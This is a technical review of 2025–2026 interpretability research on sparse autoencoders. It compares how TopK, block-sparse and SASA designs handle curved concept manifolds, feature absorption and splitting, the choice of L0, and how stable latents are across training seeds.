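A ReLU or JumpReLU latent has a fixed threshold, so it fires on everything on one side of a flat boundary. It can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from all the others. This is impossible for a cluster in the middle of a ring, because any flat boundary with the cluster on one side also has part of the ring on that side.

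A TopK latent has to outscore other latents to activate, so its boundary depends on them too. TopK can separate concepts that lie at different angles, including some that no flat boundary can isolate. But it uses the same number of latents on every input, which suits the data only if all concepts have the same number of dimensions. Hindupur and colleagues cite evidence that the number varies, since truth seems to need one dimension and days of the week two.

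"Projecting Assumptions: The Duality Between Sparse Autoencoders and Concept Geometry" introduces SpaDE, an autoencoder that allows for concepts with curved boundaries and different numbers of dimensions. SpaDE found concepts that the standard designs missed. The paper concludes that no design is best for all data, so designers must first decide how they think the model arranges its concepts.

### How latents tile a curve

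Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, looked for such shapes in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. They wrote prompts that differed mainly in one quantity, such as a day, an age or a temperature, and plotted the activations along the directions in which they varied most. The points formed smooth curves and surfaces, which the researchers call manifolds. Gradually moving an activation from the "Wednesday" region to the "Thursday" region also changed the model's predictions gradually, so the model appears to use the shape.

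An autoencoder captures a manifold, in their terms, if one small, fixed group of latents reconstructs every point on it. The group must have no more latents than the number of dimensions in the smallest flat space that contains the manifold (two for a circle). The alternative is tiling, in which different latents cover different stretches of the manifold. Tiling is called shattering when the stretches hardly overlap, and dilution when many redundant latents overlap and no small group accounts for the whole manifold.

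Bhalla and colleagues proved that an ideal decoder achieves capture if the dictionary contains the right $k$ directions, the error is small, and every pair of dictionary directions has a cosine below $1/(2k-1)$. For a circle, that limit is 1/3. In a synthetic test, TopK autoencoders came closest to capture at an intermediate L0, with shattering at lower L0 and dilution at higher L0.

None of the five designs trained on Llama, including JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka, captured the manifolds. Reconstructing a manifold took far more latents than it has dimensions. For calendar years, most autoencoders had some latents that tracked the last digit and others that tracked the decade. This is tiling by the paper's definition, but a latent for years ending in 7 isn't obviously a fault, because the last digit may be a concept the model uses.

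The researchers also tried to regroup latents after training. Firing patterns worked better for this than decoder directions, since two latents that cover different parts of a curve may point in unrelated directions. They fitted an Ising model, a method from physics that estimates how strongly each pair of latents tends to fire together or separately, after accounting for all the others. It recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and found a new one for measurement uncertainty in scientific text. The researchers still call regrouping a workaround, because latents with several meanings distort the statistics.

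### What a circle costs

Suppose a concept's activations lie on a circle of radius 1 around the autoencoder's offset, and $N$ latents point in evenly spaced directions around the circle. If only one latent may fire, the reconstruction of a point halfway between two directions is off by $\sin(\pi/N)$. If two may fire, the neighbouring latents reconstruct that point exactly, with a total strength of $1/\cos(\pi/N)$. A block of two perpendicular directions can represent any point by the coordinates $(\cos\theta,\ \sin\theta)$, which always have length 1.

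| Dictionary | Largest error with one active unit | Largest total strength without error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 latents | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 8 latents | 0.38 | 1.08 |
| 32 latents | 0.10 | 1.005 |
| 1 block of two directions | 0 | 1 |

Splitting the circle among more latents always improves both columns. With one latent active at a time, reducing the error to 0.01 takes 315 latents. The block reaches that error without splitting the circle, and its coordinates also show where on the circle the point lies.

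Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved a general version. If a concept fills part of a $d$-dimensional space at distance $t$ from the origin, and at most $k$ latents may fire for it, the number of latents needed for an error of at most $\varepsilon$ is at least

$$N \ge C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k},$$

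where $C$ does not depend on $\varepsilon$. With one active latent, a tenfold smaller error takes about ten times as many latents in two dimensions and a hundred times as many in three. The bound applies only while $k$ is smaller than $d$, because $d$ perpendicular directions with signed strengths rebuild everything. Geometry therefore forces splitting only when the sparsity budget is too tight for the concept. With a looser budget the L1 penalty still rewards extra directions, as Dalili and Mahdavi also prove, but they make no such claim for TopK.

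Their synthetic test shows that lowering L0, the number of latents active per input, can suddenly make a TopK autoencoder much worse at representing high-dimensional concepts. Each input combined four concepts, some of them with 16 dimensions. At an L0 of 64, the autoencoder spread each 16-dimensional concept over about 32 latents. At an L0 of 32, it used about 647 and reconstructed the concept much less well. Four-dimensional concepts took about eight latents in both cases.

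### Charging for blocks

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, turned this argument into a method called the block-sparse featurizer. They assume that an activation is a sum of points from a few manifolds, each of which lies in its own small subspace:

$$x = \sum_{g \in S} D_g z_g + \varepsilon.$$

$S$ is the set of active blocks. The $b$ columns of $D_g$ are perpendicular unit vectors, and $z_g$ lists the coordinates within the block. $\varepsilon$ is random noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in each entry.

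The sparsity rule follows from a probability calculation. Suppose each block is active with probability $q$, independently of the others, and that an active block's coordinates are equally likely to fall anywhere in a ball of volume $V$. An inactive block contributes a factor of $1-q$ to the probability of a set of coordinates, and an active one contributes $q/V$. The most probable coordinates for an observed activation are then those that minimise

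$$\tfrac12\Big\lVert x - \sum_g D_g z_g\Big\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \cdot (\text{number of active blocks}), \qquad \lambda = \sigma^2 \ln\frac{(1-q)\,V}{q}.$$

The penalty depends on which blocks are active but not on where the point lies within them. It also rises with block size $b$, because the volume of a ball of radius $R$ grows as $R^b$. The calculation suits flat subspaces better than curves because it assumes that points are spread evenly through the ball, and so gives a circle the same penalty as a filled disc.

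Finding the best set of blocks exactly is too slow, so Fel and colleagues propose three encoders. Each computes a raw vector $u_g$ for every block and scores the block by the vector's length.

- The vanilla version uses free encoder weights, $u_g = W_g x + c_g$, and keeps the $k$ longest vectors.
- The Grassmannian version reuses the decoder, $u_g = \gamma D_g^\top x$, where $\gamma$ is one learned number. It also keeps the $k$ longest vectors, and it forces the directions within each block to stay perpendicular.
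- The group-lasso version uses free weights but shrinks every vector by a learned threshold $\theta_g$:

$$z_g = \max\Big(1 - \frac{\theta_g}{\lVert u_g\rVert_2},\ 0\Big)\,u_g.$$

It also adds $\lambda \sum_g \lVert z_g \rVert_2$ to the loss.

With $u_g = (3,\ 4)$ and $\theta_g = 1$, the group-lasso version gives $(2.4,\ 3.2)$. The length falls from 5 to 4, but the direction, and so the position around a circle, stays the same. As Chang and Krutsylo (2026) note in *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)*, the released code works differently. It leaves vectors above the threshold unchanged and penalises the number of active blocks, much as JumpReLU does for single latents.

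Coordinates can be negative in all three versions, because banning negative values would confine each block to one corner of its subspace. The axes inside a block are arbitrary, since rotating them changes neither the rebuilt activation nor the penalty. Fel and colleagues therefore treat the length of a block's coordinate vector as the concept's strength and plot the block's output along the directions in which it varies most.

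### Known shapes and description length

Fel and colleagues tested recovery by building 128 concepts in a 128-dimensional space. Half were line segments and half were curved shapes such as circles, spheres and helices. Each input was the sum of four concepts. For each concept, they found the block whose firing best predicted the concept's presence and measured $R^2$, the share of the concept's variation that this block alone reproduced.

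The three versions averaged between 0.93 and 0.97. An oracle given the active subspaces reached 0.99. A TopK autoencoder scored about 0.53, even though the test used as many of its best-fitting latents as the concept had dimensions.

The data follow the method's assumptions, the concepts occur independently, and each method ran at its best settings. The test therefore shows that the encoders work if activations are sums of contributions from small subspaces. A rival method, a mixture of factor analysers, also learns subspaces but is limited by its assumption that each activation comes from only one of them. Its score rose from 0.38 to 0.88 when the researchers added up contributions from several of its learned subspaces. They see the same limitation in SpaDE.

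On real activations, reconstruction error can't settle the comparison, because it always falls as blocks get larger. Fel and colleagues instead counted the bits needed to transmit an activation with a fixed error:

$$L = \log_2\binom{G}{k} + L_{\text{coordinates}} + L_{\text{residual}} + \frac{L_{\text{dictionary}}}{N}.$$

The first term counts the bits needed to identify the $k$ active blocks among $G$. The other terms count the bits for the blocks' coordinates, the remaining error, and the dictionary, whose bits are divided among $N$ activations. Using blocks can make the first term much smaller. Choosing 16 of 8,192 blocks takes about 164 bits, whereas choosing 48 of 24,576 single latents, the same number of directions, takes about 497.

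On DINOv3, an image model trained without labels, the Grassmannian version gave the shortest descriptions with blocks of two to four dimensions. It beat single directions at every dictionary width and sparsity tested. These comparisons kept the number of units and active units fixed as the blocks grew, so a version with three-dimensional blocks had three times as many directions as the sparse autoencoder it beat. Its description was shorter because the residual was smaller, not because of the first term. The advantage in reconstruction shrank as dictionaries widened. For the vanilla version, the best block size ranged from one to three, so single directions sometimes did as well as any block.

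The researchers also measured how many dimensions the blocks used. Stable rank, which compares a block's total variation with the variation along its strongest direction, levelled off at about three on average, even when blocks had room for 16 dimensions. But effective rank, which gives more weight to weak directions, was about ten for vanilla and Grassmannian blocks of that size. The figure of "two to four" dimensions therefore describes the strong directions. Neither measure can distinguish one three-dimensional concept from three unrelated concepts in the same block.

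### Curves, light and pretzels

The clearest case of a reunited concept comes from InceptionV1, an older image classifier. Earlier researchers had found neurons that each detect curves at a particular orientation, and sparse autoencoders had added narrow detectors for orientations in between. Fel and colleagues found one block that responded at every orientation. When they rotated a test curve through a full turn, 59 per cent of the block's variation followed a pattern with one cycle per turn, 18 per cent a pattern with two cycles and 12 per cent a pattern with three. The two-cycle pattern explains why some neurons respond the same way to a curve and to that curve turned by 180 degrees. The second and third patterns almost disappeared when the researchers replaced everything but the first with random noise, so they come from the network, not the method.

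To find blocks in DINOv3 that tracked lighting, the researchers rendered twelve 3D models under a moving simulated sun. One block followed the amount of sunlight on the object and another followed the amount of shadow, and both responded on all twelve models. For SDXL, a text-to-image model, they prompted for a pretzel and held the pretzel block at chosen coordinates during part of the generation. Nearby coordinates gave similar pretzels. These cases show that blocks can represent continuous concepts and help to control a model, but they include no success rates for steering and no comparison with steering by single latents.

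Fel and colleagues don't think blocks suit every kind of data. They suspect that block sparsity, applied directly to language, would fit the data poorly, just as single directions fit manifolds poorly.

### Blocks in language models

Dalili and Mahdavi applied blocks to language models in a design called SASA. It keeps a fixed number of blocks per token, and its loss penalizes the number of dimensions each block uses. If $E_g$ and $D_g$ are a block's encoder and decoder, the penalty is proportional to the sum of the singular values of $D_g E_g$, which measure how strongly the block passes on each of its dimensions. For a single concept spread evenly over a sphere, they proved that the best solution uses one block for the whole concept, as long as the penalty isn't too strong. They did not prove this for sums of several concepts.

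Their main comparison used layer 7 of GPT-2 small, with 24,576 directions and an L0 of 120 for every design. SASA grouped the directions into 4,096 blocks of six, with 20 blocks active on each token. Besides the first-letter test, the researchers measured absorption in ten families, such as weekdays, colours and countries. Mean absorption is the share of the information that other latents carry, and full absorption is how often all the main latents are inactive and another fires in their place. A prediction score of 100 means no loss of accuracy. The description score measures how well a written description predicts when a unit fires.

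| Design | First letter, mean (%) | First letter, full (%) | Families, mean (%) | Prediction score | Description score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 21.7 | 22.8 | 52.7 | 99.6 | 86.3 |
| BatchTopK | 25.3 | 21.4 | 55.2 | 99.7 | 87.7 |
| Matryoshka | 37.5 | 35.0 | 46.4 | 99.6 | 88.4 |
| SASA | 11.3 | 8.7 | 23.9 | 98.7 | 83.2 |

SASA showed the least absorption, but it lost three to four times as much of the model's predictive accuracy, and its blocks were harder to describe. Its advantage on first letters also depends on the settings. Across nine combinations of width and L0, SASA had the lowest full absorption in eight but the lowest mean absorption in only four. Matryoshka did poorly here but well on Gemma 2 2B in the work of Bussmann and colleagues. The two comparisons used different models, sparsity levels and scoring rules, so it is possible that neither ranking holds in general.

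On families, SASA had the lowest mean absorption in all nine combinations, though once by only half a point. This score counts a whole block as one unit, which favours designs that use blocks. A fairer test allowed each design at most six directions per family and used a simple classifier to identify the member, such as which weekday a text mentioned. SASA's accuracy was 86.2 per cent, against 68.9 for BatchTopK, the best of the others. With 24 directions the gap was smaller, at 94.8 per cent against 86.7.

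The blocks also affect the output of Mistral 7B, another open language model. Removing the month block's subspace from an activation cut the probability that the model would name a month from 86 to 41 per cent, while removing the weekday block's subspace cut it only to 85 per cent.

### Parents and children

Putting a parent and a child in the same block can remove the reward for absorption between them. If one block contains the directions for both "dog" and "labrador", only that block is active on any dog, and the group-lasso penalty on a labrador depends on the combined length of the two parts. As the earlier calculation showed, this penalty neither rewards absorption nor favours separate directions. The user still has to find "dog" and "labrador" within the plane that the autoencoder finds.

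This works only while the family fits. With four breeds, each with its own perpendicular direction, the family has five dimensions. Three arrangements can represent it without error:

| Arrangement | Active blocks on an ordinary dog | Active blocks on one of the breeds | Does one block fire on every dog? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One block of five dimensions | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| A block for "dog" and separate blocks for breeds | 1 | 2 | Yes |
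| Two blocks of three dimensions, each with "dog" and two breeds | 1 | 1 | No |

If blocks have only three dimensions, the penalty favours the last arrangement, in which each block includes a copy of the dog direction and neither detects dogs in general. Absorption occurs again, this time between blocks, because the penalty still increases when a parent's block fires alongside a child's.

The results on GPT-2 fit this account fairly well. The ten families have between 4 and 16 members, so a six-dimensional block can hold much of a family. Reducing the blocks from six directions to two raised mean family absorption from 23.9 to 43.4 per cent. Thousands of words start with S, and for them the same change raised absorption only from 11.3 to 13.9 per cent. In a narrower dictionary at an L0 of 30, smaller blocks cut first-letter absorption from 14.9 to 7.7 per cent, while family absorption more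 than doubled.

### Concepts split between blocks

A concept that fits in one block may still be split across two. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, trained the Grassmannian version on a similar collection of 128 synthetic shapes. They used 256 three-dimensional blocks with four active, which should suit the data almost perfectly. Mean $R^2$ was 0.77, well below the figures of Fel and colleagues but above the 0.36 scored by a sparse autoencoder of the same size. Regrouping the autoencoder's latents after training raised its score to 0.60–0.65. When some shapes tended to occur together, the regrouped scores fell to 0.41–0.59, while the blocks still scored 0.77.

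Most of the shapes that one block failed to recover needed exactly two blocks. Different shapes split in different training runs, and each shape fitted into a single block in at least one of ten runs, so none was too complex for one block. Changing the number of blocks didn't help. Allowing eight active blocks instead of four made every shape split.

The two blocks in a pair usually began to learn the same shape at the same time. Their subspaces grew more alike at first, then moved apart until they were nearly perpendicular, each covering part of the shape. Jerpelea and Ananthram suggest that each block learns most from the inputs on which it fires, which reinforces its differences from the other. They admit that this doesn't fully explain the pattern, since two perpendicular parts would reconstruct best if they fired together, and the limit of four active blocks discourages that.

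Their remedy, Tournament Top-K, stops similar blocks from firing on the same input:

1. Rank the blocks by length and accept the longest.
2. Go down the ranking. If the next block's subspace overlaps by more than 0.1 with that of an accepted block, skip it and record a win for the accepted one. Otherwise accept it.
3. Stop when $k$ blocks have been accepted.
4. If the overlap between two blocks ever exceeds 0.5, let the one with more wins exclude the other whenever they meet again.

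Two blocks that share a shape can now no longer be active at the same time, which pushes each to learn the whole shape. Their overlap then passes 0.5, and one block takes over the shape. On the data with correlated shapes, the rule raised the fraction of shapes recovered well from 0.77 to 0.90. It needs a warm-up of about 16 passes through the data, because many unrelated blocks also overlap early in training.

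The problem also occurs outside synthetic data. When Jerpelea and Ananthram trained blocks on DINOv3 and CLIP, most of the concepts they examined were spread over several blocks, and they had to remove quite a few blocks at once to see an effect.

### Unrelated concepts and the choice of block size

Larger blocks reduce the pressure to split concepts, but they also let unrelated concepts share a block. Suppose two unrelated concepts share a two-dimensional block. Sharing makes no difference to the number of active blocks when only one concept is present, but it activates one block instead of two when both are. A penalty on the number of active blocks therefore never favours keeping the concepts apart and sometimes favours merging them.

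Jerpelea and Ananthram found blocks that held up to three separate one-dimensional concepts. In a crosscoder built from blocks to compare two models, a single block often combined a concept found only in the first model with one found only in the second. A SASA block in GPT-2 responded to days, months, years and seasons. These related concepts occupied different regions of the block, but a user who saw only the length of the block's activation could not tell them apart.

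Concepts differ in dimension, so a natural design lets blocks differ too. Jerpelea and Ananthram tried a mixture of one-, two- and three-dimensional blocks, but it failed under all four selection rules they tested. Plain TopK selected the larger blocks too often because their vectors were longer. Dividing by the expected length made it select the smaller blocks too often instead. The researchers calculated that a correct assignment of concepts to blocks would have had a lower loss, but training didn't find it, because moving a concept to another block raises the loss for a long time before lowering it.

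SASA instead gives every block the same number of directions and penalises it for the dimensions it uses, which only partly works. In a synthetic test with blocks of ten directions, the penalty reduced the effective rank of blocks for one-dimensional concepts from 7.1 to 4.2, though the correct rank was 1. For eight-dimensional concepts, it reduced the rank from 8.1 to 7.9.

### Using labels to organise blocks

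Chang and Krutsylo use labels to decide what goes into a block. Their Guided Group Featurizers keep the vanilla architecture but initialize some blocks with the main directions of activations on labelled objects, such as all image patches that show a bird. Two extra loss terms reward a chosen block for reconstructing the difference between an object and its surroundings, and for responding where the object is.

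AI reviewers examined the image patches to which each block responded most strongly in models with 75 blocks trained on DINOv3. They found a specific shared meaning in 60 per cent of patch pairs for the vanilla version, 68 per cent for the vanilla version with the guided version's extra loss terms, and 93 per cent for the guided version. Some mixing of meanings within a block is hard to avoid when only 75 blocks must cover all the contents of ordinary photographs, so the problem is probably less severe in wider dictionaries than the vanilla version's result suggests.

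With 4,096 blocks, guidance let one block reconstruct 43 per cent of the object-background difference, up from 21 per cent. Explained variance fell from 80 to 77 per cent.

Guidance also helped somewhat with objects whose labels the researchers had withheld from training. After training, they used a separate set of labelled images to pick the best block for each of these objects. At a false-alarm rate of about 5 per cent, that block detected the object in 66 per cent of the images that contained it, compared with 57 per cent for the vanilla version.

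## The case for larger sparse autoencoders with the right sparsity

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that single directions are the right unit for the dictionary, and that an ordinary TopK autoencoder will find them without a new training loss if it is wide enough and has the right L0. On this view, a latent that splits or mixes concepts shows that the autoencoder was too small or too sparse. They think single directions can even account for the curved shapes that motivate blocks. In one model, twelve latents for months, picked out by inspection, were enough to reproduce the shape that calendar dates form.

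### Atoms and the shortest description

The theory rests on a single postulate, a strict form of the linear representation hypothesis. There are $M$ directions $a_1, \dots, a_M$, called atoms, and every activation is exactly a sum of at most $K$ of them:

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i\,a_i, \qquad z_i \ge 0, \quad \text{at most } K \text{ of the } z_i \text{ above zero}.$$

Atoms may overlap by a limited amount. For any list $v$ of up to $2K$ positive or negative numbers, the sum $\sum v_i a_i$ must have length at least $\gamma \lVert v \rVert_2$, where $\gamma$ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. This ensures that two different sets of $K$ strengths never give the same activation.

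From this, Peng and colleagues prove that the atoms form the only efficient dictionary, provided that the inputs cover every combination of $K$ atoms at varied enough strengths. Competing dictionaries must respect the same limit on overlap. Suppose at most ten of 1,000 atoms are present on any input. Then no other dictionary of 1,000 directions can rebuild every input exactly using ten at a time, and no dictionary of any size can do it using nine. A dictionary of 999 directions must use at least 20 on some input. They also checked their theorems with Lean, a program that verifies proofs.

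They explain the result with a game in which a player invents a small vocabulary to describe daily life in as few words as possible. A player who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every morning might coin the word "sidewalktree", which saves one word in the vocabulary and one in each description of that scene. But describing a tree in a field then takes two words, "nosidewalk sidewalktree". The vocabulary is now as large as one with "tree" and "sidewalk", and it takes more words to describe a lone tree. Combining words therefore saves words only when the parts rarely occur alone.

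A real autoencoder has far fewer latents than there are atoms, so a second theorem, the recovery principle, covers dictionaries that are too small. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs that contain atom $i$, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these shares over all atoms except the $m$ most common. A dictionary of $m$ latents recovers atom $i$ if

$$p_i \ge C\,T(m),$$

where $C$ does not depend on $m$ or $M$. Common atoms therefore come first, and a wider dictionary adds rarer ones without losing those it had. The theorem requires that the dictionary may use $K$ latents per input, that its error is within a constant factor of the best possible, and that any two atoms sometimes occur apart.

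The guarantee is weak. If the frequency of the $i$-th most common atom falls as $1/i^2$, the number of guaranteed atoms grows only as the square root of the width, so quadrupling the number of latents only doubles it. Results were better in simulations by Peng and colleagues, who generated data from 4,096 atoms, with eight per input, and trained autoencoders of increasing width. When atom frequency fell moderately steeply, 94 to 96 per cent of the latents in each smaller dictionary had a counterpart with a similar firing pattern in every larger one.

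### Parents that vanish and return

A child that never occurs without its parent violates the requirement that any two atoms sometimes occur apart. A third theorem covers this case for families of one parent and two children, where the parent and exactly one child occur whenever the family is active. In such families, a wide enough dictionary has a latent that fires with the parent and a separate latent that fires with each child, at any chosen accuracy below 100%.

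The theorem promises the right firing patterns but not the right directions. If a parent with direction $p$ has strength $s_p$ and a child with direction $c$ has strength $s_c$, then for any $t \ge 0$

$$s_p\,p + s_c\,c = (s_p + t s_c)\,p + s_c\,(c - t p).$$

Both sides use two latents, and each latent fires on the same inputs as before, so we can't use the data to choose between them. A negative $t$ would give absorption, as in the proof by Chanin and colleagues. Here the child can be stronger than the parent, and a negative $t$ could then require a negative strength for the parent's latent.

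Smaller dictionaries learn mixtures of atoms, which Peng and colleagues call molecules. Take a family of "pet", "cat" and "dog":

- With one latent for the family, the best direction is mostly "pet" with a little "cat" and "dog", and it fires on every pet.
- With two latents, one points along "pet" plus "cat" and the other along "pet" plus "dog". Neither fires on every pet, so the parent seems to have vanished.
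- With three latents, and a budget that lets two of them fire together, each atom can have its own latent and the parent returns.

If splitting is only the middle stage of this sequence, designs such as Matryoshka autoencoders solve a problem that width would solve anyway.

### Tests on text embeddings

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers. They trained TopK autoencoders on about 90 million such lists, at nine widths from 512 to 131,072. They increased the number of active latents, $k$, with width, from 32 to 64 and then 128.

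Two latents could match if their decoder directions had a cosine of at least 0.7. For each pair of dictionaries, the researchers found the largest possible set of one-to-one matches. They called a latent persistent if it had a match in every larger dictionary. They also repeated the test with $k$ fixed at 128 in the smaller dictionary:

| Width | Usual $k$ | Persistent, Gemini (%) | Persistent, Nemotron (%) | Gemini with $k = 128$ (%) | Nemotron with $k = 128$ (%) |
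|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 59.2 | 50.6 | 43.2 | 41.0 |
| 4,096 | 32 | 72.6 | 69.4 | 58.7 | 63.6 |
| 32,768 | 64 | 48.5 | 38.9 | 39.3 | 41.5 |

The often quoted 70 per cent is the result for the best of these three widths. At a width of 32,768, fewer than half of the latents persisted, even though only two larger dictionaries remained to match. Frequent latents persisted much more often than rare ones, as the recovery principle predicts. Matching by firing pattern instead of direction gave 60 per cent for Gemini and 66 per cent for Nemotron at a width of 4,096.

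The researchers then compared dictionaries of 16,384 latents trained on five different collections of text. Between 26 and 59 per cent of directions matched across any two dictionaries. The baseline was principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions of greatest variation; at most 15 per cent of its directions matched, and usually almost none did. This baseline is easy to beat because principal components depend heavily on the data they come from. One of the collections also contains all the others, so shared text probably accounts for part of the agreement.

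The test of hierarchies used three sets of labels: the first letter and first two letters of words, the continents and countries of cities, and the biological classification of 123,495 species. For each label, the researchers chose the best single latent on half of the data and measured its F1 score on the other half. At every level of all three hierarchies, the average score was highest at a width of 65,536 or 131,072, so the widest dictionaries were better at detecting both parents and children. No dictionary detected continents reliably until the researchers put each city name into a question about its continent.

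As predicted, the latent for words beginning with "a" in the Gemini dictionaries missed many of these words at a middle width but few at a smaller or larger one. At a width of 512, it fired on 96 per cent of words beginning with "ab" and 99 per cent of those beginning with "as". At 2,048, it fired on only 24 and 39 per cent, and separate latents for "ab" and "as", each with some of the "a" direction mixed in, fired instead. At 131,072, it fired on 95 and 98 per cent.

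Width may not explain this, because $k$ had also risen from 32 to 128. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller dictionaries a $k$ of 128 too, the dip disappeared. They conclude that splitting may come mainly from too tight a limit on active latents, which supports their advice about L0 more than their advice about size. They also name the internal activations of language models as a natural next test. These activations describe single tokens and are the source of most of the evidence on splitting and absorption.

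### What a wrong L0 does to latents

In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue that L0 has a correct value, the number of concepts present on an average input, though researchers usually treat it as a free choice between sparsity and accuracy. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso began with five perpendicular concepts, each present on 40 per cent of inputs, so the true L0 was 2. The first concept tended to occur with each of the others. A BatchTopK autoencoder with an L0 of 2 learned all five directions exactly.

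They then started a second autoencoder from the correct answer and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. It moved away from that answer, and the latents for the other four concepts each gained some of the first concept's direction. When the first concept instead tended to be absent while the others were present, those latents gained a negative amount of its direction. In a language model, a latent for French poetry might similarly gain a small negative amount of the Harry Potter direction.

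The cause resembles hedging, except that the shortage is of active latents rather than width. If a concept is present but the limit on active latents has been reached, the active latents can reduce the error by including a little of the concepts that usually occur with their own. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso proved that when L0 is below its true value, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the reconstruction error. In a larger test with 50 concepts and a true L0 of 11, they set L0 to 5 and compared the trained autoencoder with one built from the true directions. The trained autoencoder had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct one, so ranking designs by reconstruction at a given sparsity would have favored the wrong autoencoder.

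Setting L0 too high is safer than setting it too low. Too high an L0 also mixed concepts, but many latents stayed correct, whereas too low an L0 damaged every latent. Lowering L0 from 20 to 11 during training gave the correct latents, while raising it from 2 to 11 left many wrong ones.

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose estimating it from the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of decoder directions. When latents mix concepts, their directions become more alike, and in the toy data this average was lowest at the true L0. On Gemma 2 2B, the L0 chosen this way coincided with the best sparse probing scores. They conclude that most commonly used autoencoders are too sparse. The measure assumes that true concepts have nearly perpendicular directions, so it could mislead if a model stores many related concepts along similar directions.

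Peng and colleagues apply the same reasoning to Anthropic's large autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic found latents for Alcatraz and other San Francisco sights close to one for the Golden Gate Bridge. If these latents were atoms, they should point in quite different directions. Their closeness suggests that each contains a copy of "San Francisco", because the sparsity penalty was too high for a separate city latent to fire at the same time.

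### A price or a budget

Dorrell seems to prove the opposite of the theorem on hierarchies, since in his optimal dictionaries no latent fires only when another does. But the two proofs start from different problems:

| | Dorrell's conditions | The atomic theory |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of activity | Every unit of strength adds to the loss | Up to $K$ latents are free, and more are forbidden |
| Directions allowed | Any | No $2K$ of them may come close to cancelling out |
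| Data | Any | Exact sums of atoms with freely varying strengths |
| Solutions covered | Every local optimum | Every dictionary with nearly the lowest error |

The cost of activity matters most. Suppose a labrador gives the activation $s_p\,p + s_c\,c$, where $p$ and $c$ are perpendicular and the two strengths vary independently and evenly between 0 and 1. Now tilt the labrador latent's direction slightly towards "dog", from $c$ to $c + \delta p$. The dog latent then needs a strength of only $s_p - \delta s_c$. Under an L1 penalty this saves about $\lambda\delta/2$ on an average labrador. The tilt also does some harm, because the dog latent can't go below zero when $s_p$ is smaller than $\delta s_c$, and this adds $\delta^3/12$ to the average squared error. For a small $\lambda$, the best compromise is roughly

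$$\delta = \sqrt{2\lambda}.$$

The dog latent then fails to fire on a share $\delta/2$ of labradors, or about one in ten when $\lambda = 0.02$. Any penalty on activity therefore makes the parent's latent miss some of the parent's examples, as Dorrell's conditions require. With a fixed budget that has room for both latents, the tilt adds error with no benefit, so the best $\delta$ is zero. If the budget has room for only one of them, absorption again lowers the loss.

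The gap stays small only because the strengths vary freely. If both strengths are fixed at 1, as in the simplest proofs of absorption, even a tiny penalty causes full absorption.

The limit on overlap rules out any dictionary that contains $p$, $c$ and the joint direction $(p+c)/\sqrt{2}$, because a weighted sum of these three is zero. It also rules out packing many directions into one plane, and therefore endless splitting into one latent per kind of input. It does not prevent absorption, because a dictionary of only $p$ and the joint direction satisfies the limit as long as $\gamma$ is at most 0.54. Ordinary training imposes no such limit. The atomic theory therefore rules out endless splitting by assumption, but it explains the absence of absorption by the fixed budget.

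The conclusions also conflict less than they appear to. A single input on which the child's latent fires alone can satisfy Dorrell's condition, whereas Peng and colleagues count a parent as recovered if a latent has a high F1 score. A dog latent that misses one labrador in ten can therefore pass both tests. Even at the largest width, the latent for "a" missed 7 per cent of words beginning with "ap".

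To separate the two accounts, one could build activations from known families with freely varying strengths and train two autoencoders that differ only in their sparsity rule, one with an L1 penalty and the other with TopK, setting $k$ to the true number of concepts. Both should start from the correct dictionary, so that a training failure isn't mistaken for a property of the optimum. One would then measure the share of child inputs on which the parent's latent is inactive. If the penalty on activation is what matters, this share should grow with $\lambda$ under L1 and stay near zero under TopK until $k$ falls below the true number. Widening both dictionaries far beyond the number of atoms would test whether TopK also prevents endless splitting even when overlap isn't limited.

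The existing tests can't settle the matter, because Dorrell examined an L1 autoencoder on a language model and Peng and colleagues examined TopK autoencoders on text embeddings. Even if a later result favoured the budget, a single $k$ that is right on average would be too small for some inputs, because inputs differ in how many concepts they contain. BatchTopK would ease this problem.

### Different seeds, different latents

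If a unique set of atoms exists, two training runs on the same data should find the same latents. But Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that autoencoders which differ only in their random seed can learn substantially different ones, and Peng and colleagues see this in their own Gemini dictionaries. As width grew from 512 to 32,768, the number of latents with a match in a second run rose from 470 to 17,856. This fits the recovery principle, which predicts a growing number, not a growing share. The share with a match fell from 92 per cent at a width of 512 to 87 per cent at 4,096 and 54 per cent at 32,768.

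In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders with 16,384 latents on layer 7 of GPT-2 and counted how often each latent reappeared across runs, using a cosine similarity threshold of 0.7. The average rate was about 75 per cent, but few latents were close to it. Many reappeared in almost every run, and a smaller group in almost none.

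Removing the stable latents, those that reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, hurt reconstruction and next-word prediction much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The factor of four allows for unstable latents firing less often, on 0.18 per cent of tokens compared with 0.44 per cent for stable ones. Automatic descriptions of unstable latents mentioned a substring 39 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for stable latents, which more often responded to phrases and broader meanings.

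So far this fits the atomic theory, in which common atoms are recovered first. But the unstable latents together spanned much the same subspace in each run, even though their individual directions changed, so they are not just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that each run finds different axes within a shared subspace. They reproduced the effect in synthetic data, where autoencoders recovered the subspace of some known concepts but not the concepts themselves. This favours the subspace view for part of the dictionary, though the shared subspace has far more dimensions than the small blocks proposed by supporters of that view.

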